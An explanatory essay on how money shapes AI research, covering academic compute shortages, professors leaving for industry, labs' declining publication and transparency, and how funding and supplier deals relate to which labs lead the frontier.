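According to a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, four cost about $105,000 a year. At that price, Mirendil's $10 million project would have paid for about 1,300 GPUs running continuously for three and a half months. The comparison is extreme because a single researcher was training a whole coding model, but even a tenth of that computing power would be far beyond what a typical academic could use.

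The US government has tried to narrow the gap with the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and other tools. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million, about 3% of Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion, for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre is working out how a permanent version of the resource will run.

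The pilot reached many people, but we can't tell from the number of teams whether any of them got enough compute to study large models. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on other national systems between 2014 and 2023. The current NSF award for the programme that allocates time on those systems ends in 2027.

University departments differ widely in what they can afford on their own. Among US computing departments with PhD programmes, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The $45.5 million spent by a whole department would have covered only about four days of Anthropic's research and training compute in 2025.

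Some academics still build fairly large models. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张, 2026) reports that a PhD student of the Stanford professor Sanmi Koyejo developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo joined Meta in July 2026. Theory and many small experiments need little compute, and Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often responded to a lack of resources by developing ideas that others later scaled up.

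### Who leaves

Professors were moving to companies well before ChatGPT. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups.

The share of new PhDs going into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from about 42% to about 20%, according to Stanford's AI Index figures in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The article also cites a rough count by The Atlantic, which found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

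Universities are most likely to lose young, successful researchers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built from nearly seven million papers. In the model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations and ten years' experience. The two groups differ in both experience and citations, so the figure overstates the effect of either one alone.

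Companies recruit AI researchers on the same evidence that earns academics promotion, including papers accepted at leading conferences. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. When universities reward staff for publishing at these conferences, they also help companies decide whom to hire.

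Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left academia for good earned 63% more than similar academics who changed universities. Most of the increase in departures came from young researchers moving to large, established companies, defined as those with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years old. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the shift may reflect technology companies getting older. The data largely predate the neolabs, so they can't show how many people those labs have since drawn from universities.

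Departures seem to have sped up in 2026. Besides Koyejo, 张 names Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who also went to Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli of the University of Virginia, who went to Anthropic. Companies now also recruit from outside computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. In September the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing professors to labs with more compute and potentially lucrative share listings (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

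Fortune (2025) found that academics disagreed about whether joint university and company posts had become rarer. Some thought they had, and blamed companies that offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

### Does hiring stars damage science?

Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years. For the same money, it could have paid more than 1,200 PhD students a Harvard stipend for all four years. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that such offers rest on a myth of the lone genius. They cite studies showing that larger teams produce more influential papers, and they think strong institutions accomplish more than any individual and carry on when their stars leave. They want universities to raise pay for students and postdocs instead of competing for famous professors.

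The evidence on teams doesn't settle whether star researchers are worth the money. Larger teams may get more citations because promising projects attract more people, and a company can hire a star to lead a team. If individuals mattered so little, universities would also lose little when they left. The stronger part of the argument is that professors train students and can criticise companies without risking their salaries. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, likewise warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

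Researchers who leave universities often say they couldn't do the same work there. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined DeepMind, she said she needed its data, compute and budget for research on the safety of the most advanced models. Joey Gonzalez, also at Berkeley, is worried about the departures but understands them. He told The Information that once he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped students. He expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay there. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years later, which supports his expectation.

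This reply would be weaker if companies hired researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes do this, but the International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* questions their theory and compares it to economists' habit of blaming monopoly for whatever they don't understand. Hoarding could explain a few very large offers, but it is a poor explanation for hiring at a neolab with 43 staff, which needs all of them.

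*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging whether research is trustworthy. That would cost less than training frontier models and make better use of academics' independence. But universities would still need access to the companies' models, and enough compute to test them properly.

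### Professors who start companies

Some professors start their own companies instead of joining existing ones. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford founded Noeri in 2026. Dina reports that Menlo Ventures led the company's $110 million round that November, with Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake among the strategic investors. The round was more than twice the annual research spending of a computing department at the 90th percentile.

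Noeri builds AI that keeps improving after its initial training. It studies how a company works, then changes the instructions, the tools or the choice of model for each task, and a person approves every change. The idea came partly from a project with microbiologists and immunologists at Stanford who wanted a cheaper way to use OpenAI's models. Choi said the small AI they built, which learned to use other models, outperformed GPT-5.

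This fits Aghion and colleagues' model, in which a university does the early work and a company takes over once there are likely customers. But Choi and Guestrin run the company themselves, so they didn't have to let an outside owner choose the problem. They also plan longer-term work on AI that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and learns from the results. Noeri says that smaller, specialised models make this affordable. If so, a university group might also be able to afford some of it, at least if it can keep its students and engineers.

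## Who publishes, and how private money changes it

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Google had paid for the research, but any rival could read the paper for free. A university would count that as a success, because academics earn jobs and grants from papers that other people use. A company needs another reason to publish, one that outweighs the help it gives rivals.

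### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Hiring is probably the most important reason private labs publish. Many researchers want to publish and will accept lower pay for the chance. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term because it helped recruitment.

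*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) suggests two more reasons why large technology companies publish their research. They have data and infrastructure that most readers of their papers lack, so a published method is worth more to them than to others. They also worked in neighbouring markets for years without competing much with each other.

Publishing can also set standards. Once much of the industry used Meta's PyTorch software, Meta could hire people who already knew its tools. Giving a model away can hurt rivals that charge for theirs. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because selling access to models wasn't its business.

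The main commercial reason to stop is imitation, which costs more as sales grow. Suppose a paper makes hiring easier, which is worth $20 million to a lab, but lets a rival catch up three months sooner and take 10% of the lab's sales in those months. A lab with sales of $10 million a month loses $3 million and should publish. At $1 billion a month it loses $300 million and should keep quiet. (These figures are made up.)

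Legal risk also tends to grow with sales. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Safety is another reason for secrecy, and it depends on a model's capabilities rather than its revenue. But more capable models usually earn more, so the safety and commercial reasons tend to grow together.

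Investors in a lab with no product may want it to keep its research secret, because unpublished ideas are much of what they have paid for. They also need some evidence that the ideas work. SSI gave Nvidia that evidence by showing it the research in private. This avoids the problem Arrow described, that buyers can't judge information they haven't seen, but only for one investor at a time.

### Who writes the papers

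Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found 5,889 on the subject. They added about 600 papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from one conference. They used a language model to extract details such as the senior author's employer and the number of chips used. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

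| Senior author's employer | Institutions | Papers | Average per institution | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 611 | 4,851 | 7.93 | 16.62 |
| Company | 163 | 1,425 | 8.72 | 29.05 |

These totals seem to include the rejected papers. Universities produced about three-quarters of the papers, although Google and Microsoft each produced more than any single university. The similar averages are a poor guide to a typical institution because the spread is so wide. The averages also exclude institutions that published nothing on the subject, so a company lab that keeps all its work secret doesn't lower the companies' average.

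Institutions with more computing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations. The link was clearer for total processing speed than for the number of chips. But the median accepted paper used only four GPUs, and Hao and colleagues found no strong link between compute and whether the authors worked in a university or a company. This is surprising because companies have much more compute, but it is probably because they seldom describe their largest training runs in conference papers.

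The compute data are also patchy. Only about 17% of the papers reported the number of GPUs used. Where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported. Even with perfect data, the correlation wouldn't show that extra chips produce extra papers, because rich institutions also have more staff and better-known researchers.

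The share of AI conference papers with an industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which examined 56,800 papers from five conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in papers from ten conferences to identify funders, and found that the share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022.

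A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer papers, because the five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. But in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from leading companies and universities and found signs of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024. Delays in adding papers to databases could explain some of the decline, but probably not why it was steepest at Google DeepMind.

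Since 2018, the papers that companies still publish have tended to document their code, data and experiments slightly better than academic papers do. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

### From papers to product reports

OpenAI said in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size and the main sources of its training data. By the time GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft and launched ChatGPT. Its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data, training method and compute.

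OpenAI's stated reasons were competition and safety, though Sutskever told The Verge at the time that safety was not yet as important as competition. In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI published two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but kept its best models closed.

DeepMind was already cautious about publishing in 2019, when its researchers told Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper. The company said it didn't want to scare the public about AGI. Its protein research shows how commercial plans can change what a lab shares. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the system to design drugs. Scientists protested, and six months later DeepMind released the code for academic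 use.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Strauss and colleagues think this policy and the lab's move from pure research to building Gemini may help explain why DeepMind has published fewer papers.

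DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a detailed paper on the training method, and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing, that secrecy would give it only a temporary lead, and that researchers find it rewarding when others follow their work. At the time, DeepSeek had no outside investors who might object, but it also had few sales to protect, so either could explain its openness.

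The newer startup labs differ widely in how much they share. SSI and Discovery Loop have shown their work to few outsiders, while Thinking Machines published essays and code on training methods well before its first model. AMI Labs has said it will publish papers and release much of its code. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in 2025 on a plan to build open-weight models. Some private investors evidently don't insist on secrecy, at least while a lab has little revenue to lose.

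### A measured fall in transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects on users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

Part of the latest fall comes from a harder test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the mix of companies changed. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, but only seven did so this time, half as many as the year before. The researchers had to assemble the other reports from public documents.

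Among companies in both editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Missing reports might explain some of the fall for Mistral and Anthropic, but Meta, OpenAI and Google submitted reports. At least one company, AI21 Labs, clearly became more secretive, disclosing its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The next table shows the share of available points that some of the companies earned in 2025.

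| | Sources of training data | Compute | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Open weights don't make a company transparent about everything. DeepSeek tells outsiders far more than OpenAI about how it built its model, but much less about the model's risks.

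IBM scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest total in the index's history, which shows that a company can sell a model and still describe it fully. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, so the company probably had less to protect than a frontier lab. Its customers may also have wanted the information. In the same index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on data, compute and methods. Moving closer to a product can therefore make a company more open if its customers insist on knowing what they are buying.

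### Does private money narrow research?

Critics also worry that companies change which subjects researchers study. Klinger and colleagues tested this on AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They used software to sort the papers into topics, then measured diversity in several ways. One measure multiplies the shares of two topics by the distance between them and adds up the results for every pair:

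diversity = sum of (share of topic *i*) × (share of topic *j*) × (distance between *i* and *j*)

Suppose a field has two unrelated topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, the field's diversity is 0.25. If one has 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.09. If the papers are split evenly between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, diversity is only 0.05.

On this measure, diversity grew quickly after 2012 and stopped growing around 2017. Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. They concentrated on deep learning and on uses such as language, vision and advertising, and covered health, ethics and other AI methods less.

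The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies' research still looked narrower on most measures, but many of the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft. The data may have missed small startups, which are more likely to try unusual ideas.

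Newer studies mostly agree that research has become more concentrated. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that papers became more evenly spread across them until about 2012, then less so. That turning point is about five years earlier than the one Klinger and colleagues found. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), papers on large language models at one language conference rose from very few before 2022 to about 445 in 2025, while machine translation, once the conference's leading topic, stopped growing after about 2019.

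It is harder to show that private money caused this. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) attributes the growing similarity of computer science papers to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI. Academics might have done so without private money, because the methods worked. Governments also funded much of this work. Among the papers in Hao and colleagues' study that named the type of funder, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money, and some had both.

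Companies may also have influenced academics by giving models away. Researchers in that study used Meta's Llama models more often than any others. By releasing them for free, Meta made large language models cheap to study, which probably drew some academics towards the same subject as the companies.

Studies of the researchers themselves conflict. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) cites Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding that the longer researchers spend in industry, the less novel and less cited their work becomes. But companies tend to hire people who have just done unusually successful work, so their later papers might have looked weaker wherever they went. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study that found industry teams more likely to produce disruptive and highly cited papers.

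AI research has probably narrowed, and companies have probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much it would have narrowed without them. Private money also funds alternatives to language models, such as AMI Labs' world models.

Whatever the cause, companies publish relatively little on some topics. Strauss and colleagues found about 2.3 university papers on generative AI for every company paper, but on misinformation and similar abuses they found 53 university papers and 8 company papers. Companies have the best data on how people misuse their models, but they also have a commercial reason not to publish what they find.

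### Telling safety from commercial secrecy

Some secrecy is sensible. A lab can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards could help attackers more than defenders. Publishing better training methods also helps less careful developers catch up. A lab can more easily delay a training run for safety, as Anthropic did in November 2026, if its rivals haven't read its latest methods.

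Secrecy also harms safety and science. Outsiders can't check unpublished results, and scientists rely heavily on models they can download. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that 78% of the foundation models adopted in scientific papers since 2019 were open. Of the 1,629 models they catalogued, 26% were never released.

One way to judge a company's motives for withholding information is to ask whether publishing it would be dangerous. In the 2025 index, no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. The overlap matters to anyone comparing models, because a model that has already seen the questions may get a misleadingly high score. It is hard to see how an attacker could use this information. Google and Anthropic cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but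 they did describe how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe these protections with little or no loss of security.

The length of a delay is another clue to its motive. OpenAI released GPT-2 after the misuse it feared had not appeared, which is what we would expect if the delay was for safety. A standard six-month delay like DeepMind's looks more commercial, because six months is a useful lead over a competitor, but a dangerous method would usually still be dangerous afterwards.

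The best evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict, such as a finding that a company's own product is unsafe. In 2020 Google opposed publication of a paper on the risks of large language models. Two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's work on AI ethics, lost their jobs after the dispute, although Google said Gebru had resigned. But most such cases never become public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that outsiders can rarely detect selective publication without a company's internal records.

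Labs may soon withhold models as well as papers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers about whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

A lab worried only about misuse could still show its unpublished results to independent evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, named the outside groups they pay to assess risks.

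## Whether money decides who leads

People who say that money decides who leads in AI may mean that no lab can reach the frontier without a lot of it, that enough money will get any competent lab there, or that money from some sources works better than money from others.

### Who leads, and who paid

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table compares them with three rivals. The compute figures are tentative estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

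| Organisation | Who has paid for it | Compute at the end of 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google, mostly from advertising | Perhaps just under 2 million | Among the leaders |
| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors | About 1.7 million | Among the leaders |
| Anthropic | Wealthy individuals and FTX, then venture funds, Amazon, Google and public shareholders | Probably over 1 million | Among the leaders |
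| Meta | Its own advertising business | Part of the company's 2.3 million | Behind |
| xAI | Elon Musk and private investors, now SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Behind |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund, then outside investors | No good estimate | Behind |

The three leaders started with very different funders, so no single kind of funder seems essential. But each has had the backing of at least one large cloud company for years.

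### What it costs to compete

Universities released most of the important AI models until about 2014. Companies produced about 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. Allen and Taufer point out that Epoch AI, whose database the index uses, found no notable model from a university in 2024.

The result depends partly on what counts as notable. Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950 and includes 1,102 notable models. According to Our World in Data, a model can qualify by setting a new state of the art or by being widely used. Companies have customers, so their models can meet the second test more easily. A university group that publishes an important idea and a small model to demonstrate it might not appear in the count. But universities could also qualify by setting records, as they used to do regularly.

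They probably stopped because of compute. The amount used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). An academic with four H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would need about 19,000 years to do the same work.

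At $3 an hour for each chip, those calculations would cost about $2 billion. OpenAI probably paid less, because newer chips do more work for the money. But it also had to pay for the experiments that came first.

The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so we can't infer from Anthropic's absence that it trains smaller models.

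Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of what it costs to reach the frontier. The table combines figures from SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO*, Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
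| 2024 | $386 million | $2.52 billion | $6.53 |
| 2025 | $4.58 billion | $7.33 billion | $1.60 |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $9 billion | $0.55 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

(The 2025 compute figure is higher than the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated from press reports. Total spending that year was $12.65 billion, not $9.7 billion.)

Over the whole period, Anthropic spent about $29 billion on compute and took in about $38 billion from customers. It had raised about $141 billion from investors and still had about $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic therefore reached the frontier after using only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Among Etzioni's twelve labs without a product, only Project Prometheus has raised that much. A lab with no customers would also have had to raise the money that Anthropic's customers provided.

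Staying at the frontier will cost much more. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By mid-November, the total had risen to about $901 billion.

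These contracts run for up to two decades, and Anthropic can cancel some of them. About $70 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. At the end of that month, before it listed its shares, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. That is enough to cover that year's payments even if sales are lower than expected, but Anthropic will need much more revenue to make the later ones.

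### Rich labs that fell behind

The company with the largest budget does not always lead in AI. According to Radical Ventures, which invests in AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT. Alphabet and Meta together spent about $75 billion on research and development in 2022 alone. Only part of that went to AI, but either company could easily have outspent both startups. OpenAI built ChatGPT even though Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the architecture it uses.

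Owning the most compute hasn't been enough to lead either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of these five, only Google has a leading lab of its own. Oracle mainly rents its chips to others, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all build their own models. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the large technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work. They would have less need for these hedges if they could simply buy the lead.

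Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, though Meta used much of its own to choose posts and adverts. Musk's xAI intended its compute for frontier models from the start. It raised tens of billions of dollars and built some of the world's largest data centres, in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent one of them, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, which couldn't find enough compute to meet customer demand. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI hadn't given up, since it planned a large expansion elsewhere, but it evidently had chips to spare.

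Anthropic was poorer than OpenAI for most of its history. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after it raised $122 billion that March, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Valuation is a poor measure of how good a lab's models are, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the bigger spender always wins.

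Anthropic then had a weaker summer, despite having more cash than ever. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz thought it had struggled relative to OpenAI because users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by Astra.

### Cheap labs that came close

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, staff and the chips, which High-Flyer had already bought, but many people took it to mean that a lab could now match OpenAI for that amount. A training run for V4 reportedly cost about 90 times as much, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

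Cheaper labs have nevertheless stayed surprisingly close. Between January and June 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If compute alone explained the gap, we could work out how much the followers had. With training compute growing 4.3-fold a year, a lab four months behind would have

1 / 4.3^(4/12) ≈ 0.61

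or about 61% of the leader's compute. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs almost certainly have much less than that, so they must be making up the difference in other ways.

Labs that spend less can keep close to the leaders through good research or through imitation. A follower can read published papers, see which products work and train its own model on a leading model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of training on their models' answers without permission. Coming second by a few months may therefore be much cheaper than coming first. None of the labs that spend less has yet overtaken the leaders, so their success is better evidence that money doesn't guarantee a lead than that a lab can lead without it.

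### Money follows success

Leading labs have more money partly because they lead. The table shows how quickly investors responded to Anthropic's sales. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue converted to a yearly rate.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue at about that time | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | about 37 |
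| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | over $47 billion | about 21 |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

Anthropic's valuation rose eightfold in fourteen months, but its revenue rose even faster. Investors were following its sales with some delay. About two-thirds of the $141 billion the company raised before its listing came from the February and May rounds, when its models were already among the best.

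Anthropic's spending on compute also followed its sales. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools surprised the company in 2026, and that it scrambled to sign cloud deals. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. By the third quarter it was spending at about four-fifths of the rate that OpenAI planned for 2026. Anthropic spent far less while it was catching up, so comparing the labs' budgets today would exaggerate the role of spending in its lead.

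Earlier money did help produce that success. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the year before GPT-3, and no lab could have trained GPT-3 on an academic's budget. Funding and success probably reinforce each other. A lab needs money to produce a good model, the model attracts customers and investors, and their money pays for a larger one.

Labs with rich owners offer a slightly cleaner test, because the owners had their money before the labs had achieved anything. Google, Meta, Musk and High-Flyer all funded AI labs largely with money they had made elsewhere. All four labs have produced models close to the frontier at some point, and one is among the leaders now. The sample is tiny, and rich owners can choose whom to hire. But these cases suggest that a large budget can usually get a competent lab close to the frontier, and that something else determines which lab leads.

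The influence of factors other than money is harder to measure. Radical Ventures credits OpenAI's early commitment to scaling up the transformer and Anthropic's focus on coding for their success. Those were good choices in hindsight, but other labs that made similar ones get less attention.

### How a supplier's investment comes back

Large labs now get much of their money from the companies that sell them compute. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic is an example.

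1. Amazon bought about $5 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares.
2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference.
3. The minimum averages $11 billion a year. At that rate, Amazon gets back its $5 billion as sales in less than six months.
4. Much of that revenue goes on chips, buildings and electricity. If Amazon keeps 30% after costs (a made-up but plausible figure), it earns $3.3 billion a year and makes back the $5 billion in about a year and a half.
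5. Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more from Amazon, in steps of $5 billion, as it reaches agreed levels of compute capacity.

Amazon keeps its shares in Anthropic. It also sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, and Anthropic pays it a fee on those sales. Anthropic pays such fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

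Critics are partly right to call deals like this circular, because a supplier is lending its customer the money to buy its own products. If Anthropic drew the full $20 billion within two years and paid Amazon the average yearly amount, Amazon's money would cover about 90% of the bill for those years, but only 18% over all ten. Anthropic has to find the other $90 billion from customers or other investors, so the deal makes little sense for Amazon unless it expects real demand.

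Amazon's larger gain so far is in its Anthropic shares. It valued its whole stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). That is a paper value and fairly uncertain. In its own accounts, Anthropic valued part of the stake, a set of convertible notes, $15.7 billion lower on the same day. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon could lose money on the shares just as Anthropic, its largest AI customer, was struggling to pay.

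Broadcom's arrangement is more circular. The chip company agreed to finance up to $42 billion of the rent that Anthropic owes it for chips. Anthropic can never take this money in cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Instead of paying rent, it gives Broadcom notes on which 9% annual interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. The arrangement gives Broadcom a customer and lets Anthropic use the chips years before it has to pay for them.

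Nvidia has spread its investments much more widely and owns part of nine of Etzioni's twelve labs. In GeekWire, Etzioni argued that this gives it early knowledge of promising research, locks in demand for its chips and costs it almost nothing. The last point is exaggerated. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab, the lab spends $600 million of that on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia makes 75 cents on each dollar of sales. Nvidia earns back $450 million, so the shares cost it $550 million. No ordinary venture fund can get such a big discount, but it disappears if the lab would have bought the chips anyway.

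### What suppliers get besides money

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or a cut of revenue, some rights to be consulted or to limit what the labs did with others, and confidential technical and business information. The labs got cheaper compute and money, much of which they had to spend with their investors.

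The staff warned that such deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, and could make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers. They didn't conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

The labs have since become less dependent on any one partner. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, has signed contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip and has written software to move work between them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But Anthropic must still pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. It warned in its prospectus that these suppliers also compete with it, could put their own needs first, and could learn about its business from the compute it orders.

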